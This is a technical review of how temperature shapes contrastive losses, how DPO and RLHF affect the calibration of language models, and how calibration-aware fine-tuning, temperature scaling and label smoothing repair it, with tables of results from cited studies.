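The fraction is the softmax probability of picking the positive from all the candidates, and the temperature τ sets how sharp the softmax is. With a single negative, the loss becomes −log σ((s_+ − s_1)/τ), which has the same form as the DPO loss with 1/τ in place of β. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues write DPO as a contrastive loss with one negative.

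### How temperature distributes the push

Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, differentiate the loss with respect to each similarity. If P_k is the softmax probability of negative k, the derivative is P_k/τ for that negative and −(Σ_k P_k)/τ for the positive. The pull on the positive therefore equals the total push on the negatives. Negative j receives the share

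r_j = exp(s_j/τ) / Σ_k exp(s_k/τ)

The table gives these shares for three negatives with similarities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0 to the anchor.

| Temperature | Similarity 0.8 | Similarity 0.5 | Similarity 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| 0.07 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

At a low temperature, almost the whole push falls on the nearest negative. Negatives close to the anchor are called hard negatives.

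To find the limit as τ goes to zero, Wang and Liu rewrite the loss as log(1 + Σ_k exp((s_k − s_+)/τ)). Terms for negatives less similar to the anchor than the positive vanish. Terms for more similar negatives explode, and the largest dominates the sum. The loss therefore approaches

(1/τ) × max(0, s_max − s_+)

where s_max is the similarity of the nearest negative. With s_+ = 0.7, τ = 0.01 and the three negatives above, the loss is 10.0, which equals (0.8 − 0.7)/0.01.

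This limit is a zero-margin triplet loss, which is a hinge loss on one anchor, one positive and one negative. RRHF's ranking term has the same form. *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2020) derives a margin of 2τ for one negative. But that derivation combines two approximations, one requiring a gap much larger than τ and the other a gap much smaller than τ, so the zero-margin limit is more reliable.

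Wang and Liu also trained models at both extremes. With the zero-margin loss, the model learned nothing useful. The infinite-temperature loss, which pushes all negatives equally, reached 48.1% accuracy on ImageNet100 (images from 100 classes), compared with 75.1% for InfoNCE at τ = 0.3. When they applied the equal push to only the nearest 4,095 negatives, accuracy rose to 74.3%. InfoNCE's advantage therefore seems to come from its concentration on hard negatives.

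### Uniformity and tolerance

Concentrating on the nearest negatives spreads the embeddings more evenly over the sphere, a property called uniformity. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) describes uniformity as high entropy in the distribution of embeddings. But the nearest negatives are also the most likely to show the same kind of object as the anchor. Wang and Liu define tolerance as the average similarity between images of the same class, and argue that training has to trade it off against uniformity.

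They tested twelve temperatures from 0.05 to 1.0 on four image datasets. After training each encoder for 200 epochs, they froze it and trained a linear classifier on its features. The table gives the classifier's accuracy at six of the temperatures.

| Temperature | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 | SVHN | ImageNet100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 76.1% | 49.8% | 89.0% | 63.9% |
| 0.07 | 79.8% | 51.8% | 92.6% | 71.5% |
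| 0.2 | 83.8% | 56.1% | 95.5% | 75.4% |
| 0.3 | 83.3% | 56.4% | 95.5% | 75.1% |
| 0.5 | 82.5% | 54.2% | 94.7% | 71.1% |
| 0.9 | 82.0% | 50.2% | 92.7% | 65.9% |

Accuracy peaked at a temperature of 0.2 or 0.3 on every dataset. On ImageNet100, raising the temperature from 0.07 to 0.7 increased tolerance from 0.09 to 0.43 and lowered the uniformity score from 3.92 to 3.32. High temperatures reduced accuracy much less on CIFAR10 and SVHN, which have ten classes each, than on the datasets with a hundred classes, perhaps because fewer classes need less separation.

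Tolerance doesn't fully explain these results. Wang and Liu also trained with a version of InfoNCE that uses only the nearest negatives. At τ = 0.7 on ImageNet100, its tolerance was 0.12 and its uniformity 3.93, close to the values for ordinary InfoNCE at τ = 0.07. Yet its accuracy was 74.7%, about three points higher. Two encoders can have nearly the same average spread but differ in how well they arrange the classes.

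The best temperature also depends on the task. *Temperature-Free Loss Function for Contrastive Learning* (2025) shows that it varies with the number of negatives. At τ = 0.25, the paper's formula gives an already perfectly separated example a gradient about 15 times as large with fifteen negatives as with one. For CLIP, which matches images with captions, *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) found that further contrastive training at τ = 0.01 improved accuracy at every batch size from 128 to 2,048.

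### False negatives

A false negative is an item that training pushes away from the anchor even though the two have the same meaning. If a dataset has ten equally common classes, about one negative in ten belongs to the anchor's class. InfoNCE has no term to account for false negatives. Wang and Liu point out that two negatives can swap places on the sphere without changing the loss, even if one arrangement groups similar images together and the other separates them.

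Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Aware Contrastive Learning*, argue that false negatives make up more of the hard negatives as the encoder improves. They therefore let the temperature rise with the average similarity A of the positive pairs:

τ = τ_0 × [1 + α(A − A_0)]

With τ_0 = 0.1, α = 0.5 and A_0 = 0, the temperature rises from 0.11 when A is 0.2 to 0.145 when A is 0.9. The method also reweights the loss to offset gradients that shrink when there are few negatives. On ImageNet-100, accuracy was 75.5% with ordinary training, 77.3% with reweighting alone, and 78.3% with both reweighting and the adaptive temperature. On the full ImageNet, adding the adaptive temperature to reweighting raised accuracy by only 0.2 points.

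*TeMo* (Duka, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) gives every pair its own temperature between 0.01 and 0.05, with higher temperatures for more similar pairs. In models trained on images and captions, ordinary InfoNCE ranked the correct image first for 42.1% of captions in the Flickr30k dataset. Pair-specific temperatures lowered this to 36.2% when used alone from the start, but raised it to 44.0% when phased in gradually. Duka and colleagues suspect that early softening, before the encoder's similarities mean much, prevents it from separating hard negatives.

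In contrast, *Difficult Examples Hurt Unsupervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) derives an error bound that favours lower temperatures for difficult pairs. The advice may conflict because high similarity has two possible causes. The push between two items should be weaker if they mean the same thing and stronger if they only look alike. Without labels, the loss cannot distinguish these cases.

### Calibration after contrastive training

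Supervised contrastive learning removes false negatives more directly, by using labels to treat all images of the anchor's class as positives. But it can cause the opposite problem, class collapse, in which individual images of the same class become harder to tell apart. *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2025) traces this to a poor balance between the supervised and self-supervised losses.

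An encoder outputs embeddings, not class probabilities, so researchers measure calibration only after adding a classifier. *Supervised Contrastive Learning* compared such classifiers with networks trained on cross-entropy, the ordinary classification loss. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) of both on ImageNet.

| Network | Training loss | Clean images | Most corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
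| ResNet-50 | Cross-entropy | 0.039 | 0.098 |
| ResNet-50 | Supervised contrastive | 0.024 | 0.100 |
| ResNet-200 | Cross-entropy | 0.045 | 0.052 |
| ResNet-200 | Supervised contrastive | 0.041 | 0.103 |

Contrastive training gave slightly better calibration on clean images. According to a caption in the paper, its calibration error does not increase with corruption, but the paper's numbers show that it does. For the larger network, the contrastive version ended with twice the error.

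Hebbalaguppe, Shastry and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration*, trained a ResNet-50 encoder with the supervised contrastive loss, froze it and fitted a linear classifier. On a version of CIFAR100 with some rare classes, ECE was 0.138, compared with 0.217 for ordinary training. Accuracy also rose from 47.6% to 58.5%, which could by itself explain the lower ECE if the classifier was overconfident. On standard CIFAR100, ECE fell only slightly, from 0.060 to 0.052. Combining the contrastive encoder with MixUp, which trains on blends of images, gave an ECE of 0.270 on CIFAR100, compared with 0.055 for MixUp alone.

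Contrastive training does not always lead to overconfidence either. *How (Mis)calibrated is your Federated CLIP and what to do about it?* (2025) tested CLIP on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 without further training. Dividing its logits by about 0.5, which makes predictions more confident, improved its calibration. In all these studies, calibration depends heavily on the step that converts similarities or embeddings into probabilities, so they provide little evidence about a preference loss that changes a language model's probabilities directly.

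### Where the comparison with preference losses holds

Like DPO, InfoNCE acts only on relative scores. Adding a constant to every similarity leaves it unchanged.

InfoNCE and DPO also both give the largest updates to pairs that training has not yet separated. Raising β in DPO strengthens this emphasis, much as lowering τ does in InfoNCE. Suppose one pair's likelihood gap has shrunk by 5 since the reference model and another's has grown by 5. The first pair's step factor is 1.6 times the second's at β = 0.1 and 148 times at β = 1. However, InfoNCE divides each anchor's update among many negatives, while DPO has only one rejected response per pair, so β can shift the emphasis only between pairs.

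A rejected response can resemble a false negative, since it may be a good answer that an annotator liked slightly less. This problem could be more common in preference data than in contrastive learning, because both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, while most contrastive negatives are unrelated to the anchor. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, for example, most pairs consisted of two refusals. But a preference label carries some information about which response is better, whereas negatives in ordinary contrastive training are chosen without any judgement of quality.

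### Where the comparison fails

After contrastive training, developers usually keep the embeddings and discard the softmax over the batch of negatives. Pushing two embeddings apart does not force the anchor closer to any particular third item, and all of them can spread over the sphere. A language model still needs its softmax to produce output, and the probabilities must sum to one. When training pushes down a rejected response, much of the probability it loses can go to the most likely response, which is called the squeezing effect. The kind of repulsion that spreads embeddings out can therefore concentrate a language model's output.

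Two cosine similarities can differ by at most 2, so at τ = 0.1 the scaled difference in InfoNCE cannot exceed 20, whereas the likelihood gap in DPO is unbounded. Raising the temperature is therefore not a remedy that transfers to DPO. The equivalent change is lowering β, which spreads the gradient more evenly over pairs but also requires a larger likelihood gap to represent the same preference.

### Diverse representations and diverse outputs

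Li and colleagues measured how widely language models spread their internal representations. They ran 15,000 pieces of web text through each model, recorded the hidden vector at the last token of each text and computed the eigenvalues of the vectors' covariance matrix. They then scaled the eigenvalues to sum to one and took the exponential of their entropy. The result, called RankMe, estimates how many dimensions the representations effectively use. The Vendi score uses the same formula, but to compare several responses to one prompt rather than representations of different texts.

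In the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3.1 models, RankMe rose during supervised fine-tuning and again during DPO. Li and colleagues relate the second rise to DPO's contrastive form, since contrastive losses also raise the rank of image representations. RankMe then fell during reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the final model solved more than the DPO model when each had 16 attempts per problem, but fewer when each had 256. Li and colleagues interpret this as a loss of exploration. The comparison includes no model from before DPO, so it does not show whether DPO widened or narrowed the range of answers.

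A higher RankMe does not imply more varied output. A model could represent a thousand prompts in a thousand directions and still give only one answer to each. Output can also become less varied while RankMe stays constant. Suppose the logits are a fixed linear function of the hidden vector, and training doubles every hidden vector. All eigenvalues grow fourfold, so their proportions and RankMe do not change. But logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 4, 2 and 0, and the entropy of the next token falls from 0.83 to 0.44 nats. Li and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational.

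## What preference training does to calibration

A policy trained with DPO can have exactly the right implied preference probability and still almost never write the less popular of two responses. How far its output departs from people's votes depends on β and on the reference model. At the minimum of the DPO loss, the policy's odds of writing response A rather than response B are

policy odds = reference odds × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

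where p is the share of people who prefer A. Suppose that p is 0.60 and that the reference model finds both responses equally likely. With β = 0.1, the odds are 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1. Of all the times the policy writes one of these two responses, it writes A 98% of the time. With β = 1, it writes A 60% of the time. The table gives A's share for other values, again with an indifferent reference model.

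| Share of people preferring A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.98 | above 0.999 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.94 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |

*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* points out that dividing β by some factor and multiplying the change in the gap by the same factor leaves the DPO loss unchanged but changes the KL divergence from the reference model. Two runs with the same training loss can therefore produce policies of very different sharpness.

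In practice, policies often stop well short of these values. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) measured how often DPO-trained policies gave the chosen response a higher likelihood than the rejected one on held-out UltraFeedback pairs. The rate exceeded half only when β was small enough. With a larger β, the policy stayed too close to the reference model to reverse that model's ranking of the two responses. Lowering β improved the ranking but could also degrade the policy.

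### Preference collapse

Reference models rarely give two responses equal probability. If 60% of people prefer A, but the reference model writes A 10% of the time and B 90%, the ideal policy writes A 14% of the time at β = 1 and 86% of the time at β = 0.1. Neither figure matches the 60% preference rate.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, trace this mismatch to the KL penalty. The ideal policy, which is the same for RLHF and DPO, reproduces the reward model's preferences when β = 1 and the reference model is uniform over all valid responses, which no language model is. Neither a perfect reward model nor replacing the KL divergence with another f-divergence removes the bias. Stopping training early reduces it but does not change the training target. In the most extreme cases of preference collapse, the policy virtually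 ignores minority preferences.

Xiao and colleagues measured how lopsided real reference models are by generating two responses to each prompt and calculating each response's share of the pair's combined likelihood. For both Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the shares under the reference model were mostly close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were spread much more evenly. The researchers suspect that differences in length are responsible. If every token has probability 0.5, a response 20 tokens longer than another is about a million times less likely.

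However, this measurement compares two exact texts. As with refusals, a policy that rarely uses one wording of a minority view may still express that view often. Testing whether a policy has lost opinions would require grouping responses by the opinion they express.

### Preference matching

Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, so that training maximizes the average of r(x, y) − log π(y|x). Let π* be the policy that writes each response with probability exp(r(x, y))/Z(x), where Z(x) is the sum of exp(r) over all responses. Then

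average of [r(x, y) − log π(y|x)] = log Z(x) − KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term on the right does not depend on the policy, so the maximum lies at π = π*. The odds of A against B are then exp(r_A − r_B), which are the Bradley-Terry odds. Xiao and colleagues call such a policy "preference matching" and prove that only this regularizer yields it, up to terms that do not affect the optimum. They want this property only for prompts with no single correct answer. On a factual question, it would make the model wrong as often as people are.

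The method failed when applied directly. OPT-1.3B's perplexity (the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities) rose above 2,300, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF, and its text no longer read naturally. Nearly all possible token strings are nonsense, and there are so many that even a small probability for each adds up. A modified version therefore applies the entropy bonus only where the reference model's probability is at least α, and keeps an ordinary KL penalty elsewhere.

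The measure of success was matching divergence, the KL divergence between the policy's relative preference for two sampled responses and the reward model's. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B at β = 1.

| Method | Matching divergence | Mean length in tokens | Perplexity | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | 2.23 | 108 | 4.82 | 1.05 |
| Preference matching, α = 0.5 | 1.62 | 227 | 5.08 | 0.96 |
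| Preference matching, α = 0.3 | 1.57 | 254 | 5.64 | 0.79 |
| Preference matching, α = 0.1 | 1.71 | 256 | 10.73 | 0.56 |

The best setting cut the divergence by about 30%, and on OPT-1.3B the largest cut was 41%. But responses more than doubled in length, and entropy fell even though the method rewards it. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the threshold α concentrates the policy on responses that were already likely. The change in length could also explain the lower divergence. If nearly all responses run to about 250 tokens, the two responses in a pair differ less in length, and that alone makes their likelihoods differ less.

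The target in these experiments was the reward model, not people. Additional runs used β = 0.1 and β = 0.5 but divided the rewards by β in both the target and training, so they do not show how far a policy with a small β departs from people's actual votes.

### From preference pairs to exam answers

Collapse on preference pairs is a failure to match votes, but the better-known calibration problem concerns facts. The GPT-4 technical report that OpenAI published in 2023 shows the model's calibration before and after post-training. Xiao and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on restoring calibration, credit the report with the first observation that RLHF made a well-calibrated model less calibrated.

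They argue that preference collapse is the cause. A policy that learns to put nearly all its relative probability on one response in each training pair does the same with unseen pairs, including the options of a multiple-choice question. It then strongly favours one letter whether or not it is correct.

Xiao and colleagues tested four models on 2,000 questions from MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), MedMCQA (medical entrance exams) and OpenBookQA (elementary science). The models' ECE ranged from 0.142 to 0.201. For one model, Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B, they also plotted ECE after pre-training, SFT and DPO, and it reached 0.195 after DPO.

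This evidence shows that poor calibration accompanies preference training, but it does not isolate the effect of the preference loss. No run changes the loss or β while keeping the data fixed, and the Tulu model's training stages differ in both data and objective. One of the four models, Vicuna-7B, may have had no preference training. The paper describes it as aligned by RLHF, but its appendix describes only fine-tuning Llama 2 on about 125,000 user-shared conversations. Vicuna also gave the chosen response the higher likelihood in only 23% of UltraFeedback pairs, compared with 71% to 75% for the three DPO models. Yet its ECE was 0.142, close to the 0.156 of Olmo 2, which was trained with DPO.

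The argument is also missing a step between the formula for policy odds and the probabilities of the letters A to D after an exam question. The formula applies to the answers in preference pairs, most of which are long responses to open-ended prompts. Training could sharpen all of the network's outputs at once, but a preference loss is not the only possible cause of that.

### Calibration after supervised tuning alone

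SFT can damage calibration before preference training begins. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (Huang, Lu and Zeng, 2025) fine-tuned three base models on each of three instruction datasets. The table shows their ECE on MMLU without label smoothing, which the paper studies as a remedy.

| SFT dataset | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.134 | 0.113 | 0.343 |
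| Tulu 3 mixture | 0.096 | 0.050 | 0.341 |
| OpenHermes | 0.071 | 0.038 | 0.353 |

For Llama-3-8B, the choice of dataset alone changed ECE by a factor of three. Two DPO models built on different supervised stages could therefore differ greatly in calibration for reasons unrelated to DPO.

*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, also reports calibration values for the base models. The study tested models on MMLU-ProX, which covers 29 languages with up to ten options per question, and on GlobalMMLU, which covers 42 languages with four options per question.

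| Model | Benchmark | Base model | After OpenHermes | After Tulu 3 mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | MMLU-ProX | 0.040 | 0.171 | 0.100 |
| Gemma-2-2B | GlobalMMLU | 0.051 | 0.317 | 0.185 |
| Mistral-7B | MMLU-ProX | 0.150 | 0.132 | 0.129 |
| Mistral-7B | GlobalMMLU | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.066 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU-ProX | 0.143 | 0.159 | 0.163 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GlobalMMLU | 0.023 | 0.071 | 0.073 |

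Expected calibration error (ECE) rose after supervised tuning in ten of the twelve comparisons, by between 0.012 and 0.266. Supervised tuning therefore explains much of the miscalibration in some models and little in others. Tuning also affected calibration in languages missing from the tuning data. On questions in Yoruba, the tuned model became more confident but no more accurate.

Both papers suggest that fine-tuning makes a model's internal features less diverse. They rely on a theoretical bound that allows calibration error on unfamiliar data to grow as features become more dependent on one another. Neither tests this explanation by controlling feature diversity directly.

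### Three training methods on the same data

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) come closer to a controlled comparison in *Know When You're Wrong*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct separately with SFT, GRPO (a reinforcement-learning method) and DPO (β = 0.05), each for 1,600 steps on the same data from seven benchmarks. For classification tasks, they took confidence from the probabilities of the valid labels. For open-ended tasks, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

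Besides ECE, they report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means confidence does not help find errors.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that GRPO and DPO make a model's confidence less reliable, which is true of both methods when they are compared with SFT. Relative to the starting model, however, both improved ECE by lowering it, and only DPO made AUROC worse.

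The starting model had already gone through reinforcement learning and was badly overconfident. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, Xie and colleagues sorted its answers by confidence into ten equal-sized groups. In nine of them, the average confidence rounded to 1.000, including one with 65% accuracy. After DPO, nine groups still averaged 1.000. After SFT, the averages ranged from 0.61 to 0.99 and followed accuracy closely. DPO did not correct this model's overconfidence, but the experiment doesn't show how much DPO would harm the calibration of a model that started out well calibrated.

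Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE after DPO to higher accuracy. If confidence is always 1, ECE equals the share of wrong answers, so fewer mistakes lower it. This explanation fits BoolQ, where accuracy rose by 4.8 points and ECE fell by 0.044, but not TriviaQA without supporting documents, where ECE dropped from 0.255 to 0.172 even though accuracy fell slightly, from 54.2% to 53.3%.

For classification tasks, each preference pair in this experiment consisted of the correct label and a random wrong one, so the formula for policy odds applies directly to the answers. Suppose a model cannot tell apart a group of yes/no questions, and "yes" is correct for 60% of them. SFT has its lowest loss when the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.60, which is perfectly calibrated. With an indifferent reference model and β = 0.05, DPO has its lowest loss at odds of 1.5^20, or more than 3,000 to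 1. The model would be almost certain of an answer that is wrong 40% of the time. Preference collapse is the same thing as overconfidence when the pairs are competing answers to a factual question, but the link between them is a hypothesis when the pairs are two essays or two pieces of advice.

Differences in training data probably explain why SFT did well while instruction tuning harmed calibration. Xie and colleagues trained on labels from the same seven benchmarks they tested on, and included examples of judging whether an answer was correct. Instruction datasets mostly teach a model how to respond to requests. Cross-entropy pulls a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its training data, which helps calibration on exam questions only if the training data resemble them.

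### Changing β and capping the gap

If a wide gap causes overconfidence, lowering β should increase ECE and capping the gap should reduce it. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li et al., 2026) offers some evidence on both predictions.

Huang and colleagues first compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions on 22,267 factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the answer. ECE was between 0.017 and 0.097 for the base models and between 0.262 and 0.400 for the tuned ones. Wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95 were 10 to 35 times as common in the tuned models. This comparison doesn't separate the effects of SFT from those of preference training, but they also examined each stage on its own in one Llama-3.1-8B series. They report that SFT lowered the entropy of the model's decisions and preference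 optimization then widened the margins between logits.

Prompt format accounts for part of the increase. The next table shows how many wrong answers the tuned models gave with a confidence of at least 0.95, both with the usual chat format and with the plain prompts used for the base models.

| Model | Base, plain prompt | Tuned, chat format | Tuned, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
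| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that changes to the weights account for most of the overconfidence. Their counts support this only for Mistral, and only narrowly, since removing the chat format eliminates 49% of the increase. Removing it eliminates 66% of the increase for Qwen and 85% for Llama. The weight changes still contribute, because the tuned models made more confident errors than the base models on identical prompts.

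Huang and colleagues reported an ECE of 0.370 at β = 0.20 and 0.389 at β = 0.05. ECE rose at the lower β, as predicted, but only slightly, even though the ideal change in the gap is four times as large there. Training may have stopped far from the ideal in both cases, or other causes of overconfidence may matter more. A target margin also exaggerates the implied preference probability, but Meng and colleagues did not measure ECE when they varied SimPO's margin.

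The evidence from capping the margin is stronger because the comparison changes how training treats the margin itself. Huang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with ordinary DPO and with a version that limits the margin, and the limit reduced high-confidence errors by up to 35%, or 850 errors. But the benefit appeared when training ran for several epochs. The limit stays inactive in standard training on preferences that the model's knowledge supports. Margin growth therefore seems to contribute to overconfidence mainly in long training runs.

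### Calibration-aware fine-tuning

A developer who has only the finished model can still try to repair its calibration. Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained each of their four models further on 3,000 multiple-choice questions from the same sources as the test set. Their basic method, calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), is SFT on the correct letter. A second version, regularized CFT, also trains the model to predict the text of the question and adds a penalty for miscalibration. It sorts questions into ten bins by confidence, and the penalty pulls the confidence in each bin towards that bin's accuracy.

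The table gives ECE and accuracy on the 2,000 test questions. Temperature scaling adjusts the probabilities without further training and does not change accuracy.

| Model | ECE before | Temperature scaling | CFT | Regularized CFT | Accuracy before | CFT | Regularized CFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.090 | 62.3% | 64.1% | 83.4% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.047 | 43.4% | 44.8% | 60.2% |
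| Olmo 2-7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.099 | 62.1% | 66.1% | 85.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.098 | 63.3% | 65.1% | 83.0% |

CFT reduced ECE from 14.2–20.1% to 2.4–6.5% and slightly raised accuracy. It also kept the benefits of preference training. The share of UltraFeedback pairs in which the Tulu model favoured the chosen response rose from 73.0% to 74.6%, and an automatic judge found its responses about as good as before. A model can therefore rank preference pairs well without being overconfident on exams. These results do not show what caused the overconfidence, because training on correct answer letters should help whether it came from DPO, SFT or something else.

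Xiao and colleagues explain the results with two regimes, divided by a critical accuracy, which is the highest accuracy a model of a given kind can reach with an ECE of zero. Models below it are in the "calibratable" regime, where training can remove the calibration error without reducing accuracy. In the "non-calibratable" regime above it, some calibration error must remain. They place the original models in the first regime and the more accurate models from regularized CFT in the second.

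Nobody knows the critical accuracy for a real network, and Xiao and colleagues leave finding it to future work. The regimes describe what a particular network and training method can achieve. The limit does not follow from the definition of ECE, since a model that answers 83% of questions correctly and always gives its chosen letter a probability of 0.83 has an ECE of zero.

The evidence for the calibration penalty itself is weak. For three of the four models, removing it left ECE almost unchanged and improved accuracy. Tulu, for example, had an ECE of 0.088 and an accuracy of 89.6% without the penalty, compared with 0.090 and 83.4% with it. The penalty clearly improved ECE only for Vicuna, from 0.122 to 0.047, but it also reduced Vicuna's accuracy from 83.2% to 60.2%. A much stronger penalty lowered ECE for most models but cut accuracy below 50%.

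The accuracy gains from regularized CFT also did not transfer. The Tulu model gained 21 points on the test questions but less than two on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions from outside the training sources. CFT still improved calibration on ARC-Challenge, where ECE fell for all four models, for example from 0.133 to 0.023 for Olmo 2.

### What temperature scaling can repair

Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues popularized for image classifiers, divides all logits by a constant T before the softmax. Developers choose T on a separate set of labelled questions. The division raises the odds between any two options to the power 1/T. With T = 2, odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1, so if there are only two options, a confidence of 0.90 becomes 0.75. The order of the options stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

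Temperature scaling reverses what a small β does to the ideal policy. If β = 0.1 turns odds of 1.5 into 1.5^10, then T = 10 turns them back into 1.5. The correction is easy to apply when the model chooses among only a few answer letters. In the experiments of Xiao and colleagues, a single temperature removed between 42% and 60% of the calibration error on the test questions, so much of the error came from all probabilities being too extreme by a similar amount. Temperature scaling even beat CFT for all four models on class-wise ECE, which checks the probability of every letter instead of only the chosen one.

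The correction does not work for whole responses. Applying a temperature of 1/β to the ideal policy's response probabilities makes them proportional to π_ref^β × exp(r). With β = 0.1, a string with a probability of 10^−100 under the reference model is weighted as if that probability were 10^−10. Nonsense would then take up much of the output, as it did when Xiao and colleagues first tried preference matching. Raising the temperature of each token during generation is a different operation, and it does not recover the ideal odds between responses either.

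A single temperature also has to suit every kind of question. If a model is overconfident in medicine and underconfident in history, any temperature that improves calibration in one subject worsens it in the other. In the 2025 experiments, the temperature chosen on the training sources helped some models more than others on ARC-Challenge. Vicuna's ECE fell from 0.085 to 0.022, below CFT's 0.033, while Olmo 2's fell only from 0.133 to 0.116.

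Temperature scaling cannot restore information about which answers are wrong. When a model judges its own answer with "Yes" or "No", changing T shifts the confidence values but not their order, so AUROC stays the same. The DPO model of Xie and colleagues would therefore be no better at detecting its errors after the correction. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang and colleagues found a more severe loss of this kind using semantic entropy, which measures how much several sampled answers to a question differ in meaning. Its AUROC was 0.78 for base models and 0.51 for instruction-tuned ones. When they sampled the tuned models ten times on questions that had produced a confident error, 68% of those errors recurred as the same invented answer.

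## Label smoothing and limits on the gap

When each preference pair has only one label, the DPO loss keeps falling as the likelihood gap grows. In image classification with one correct class per image, cross-entropy loss also keeps falling as the correct logit rises further above the others, and a network trained this way tends to become overconfident. Label smoothing gives the loss a finite minimum by setting the target probability of the given label slightly below 1.

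### The softened target

With K classes and a smoothing factor α, the target probability for class k is

(1 − α)y_k + α/K

where y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the target is 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the other nine. Cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the target, so the best distance between the correct logit and any other is

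log((1 − α + α/K) / (α/K)) = log(1 + K(1 − α)/α)

In the example this is log 91, or 4.5. With α = 0 it is infinite. It also grows with the number of classes, to 14.6 for a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens at the same α.

The smoothed loss splits into two parts:

smoothed loss = (1 − α) × cross-entropy + α × KL(u ‖ s) + constant

Here s is the predicted distribution and u is the uniform one. Cross-entropy pushes the correct logit away from the others, and the KL term pulls all the logits together. *The Devil is in the Margin* (Liu, Ben Ayed and colleagues, 2021) compares the KL term with the average distance of the logits below the largest one. The KL term is never larger than this average and is at most log K smaller. Smoothing therefore penalizes all logit distances, including harmless ones.

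Label smoothing makes the loss improper. If the true probability of a class is p, the loss is lowest when the network predicts (1 − α)p + α/K rather than p, where α is the smoothing weight and K is the number of classes. With two classes and α = 0.1, the best prediction for a true probability of 0.80 is 0.77. A network that matched the true frequencies would therefore become slightly underconfident. Smoothing can still improve calibration in practice because large networks fit their training labels almost perfectly and are too confident on new data.

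### Better calibration, less information

Engineers first used label smoothing to improve accuracy. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) found that it also improves calibration. The table compares the expected calibration error (ECE) of label smoothing with that of hard labels, with and without temperature scaling.

| Task and network | Hard labels | Hard labels with temperature scaling | Label smoothing |
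|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | 0.150 | 0.021 | 0.024 (α = 0.05) |
| ImageNet, Inception-v4 | 0.071 | 0.022 | 0.035 (α = 0.1) |
| English-German translation, Transformer | 0.056 | 0.018 | 0.019 (α = 0.1) |

Temperature scaling did slightly better each time. In translation, however, label smoothing improved the output more than temperature scaling could, even though the smoothed model gave the correct translations a lower likelihood. Better calibration explains only part of that improvement.

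Smoothing also has the drawback of removing information about how each example resembles other classes. Müller and colleagues plotted the activations of the layer just before the logits. With hard labels, the images of each class formed a broad cluster, and an image's position in the cluster showed which other classes it resembled. With smoothing, the clusters were tight and each image was about equally far from all the other classes. In one plot, the hard-label network placed some poodles nearer than others to the tench, a fish, and smoothing virtually erased these differences.

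The lost information matters in distillation, where a small "student" network learns to reproduce the probabilities of a larger "teacher". On handwritten digits, a teacher trained with hard labels and dropout had an error rate of 0.67%, and its student had 0.74%. A teacher trained with smoothing instead of dropout had a lower error rate, 0.59%, but its student's was higher, at 0.91%. Müller and colleagues conclude that distillation depends on information about which wrong answers are nearly right.

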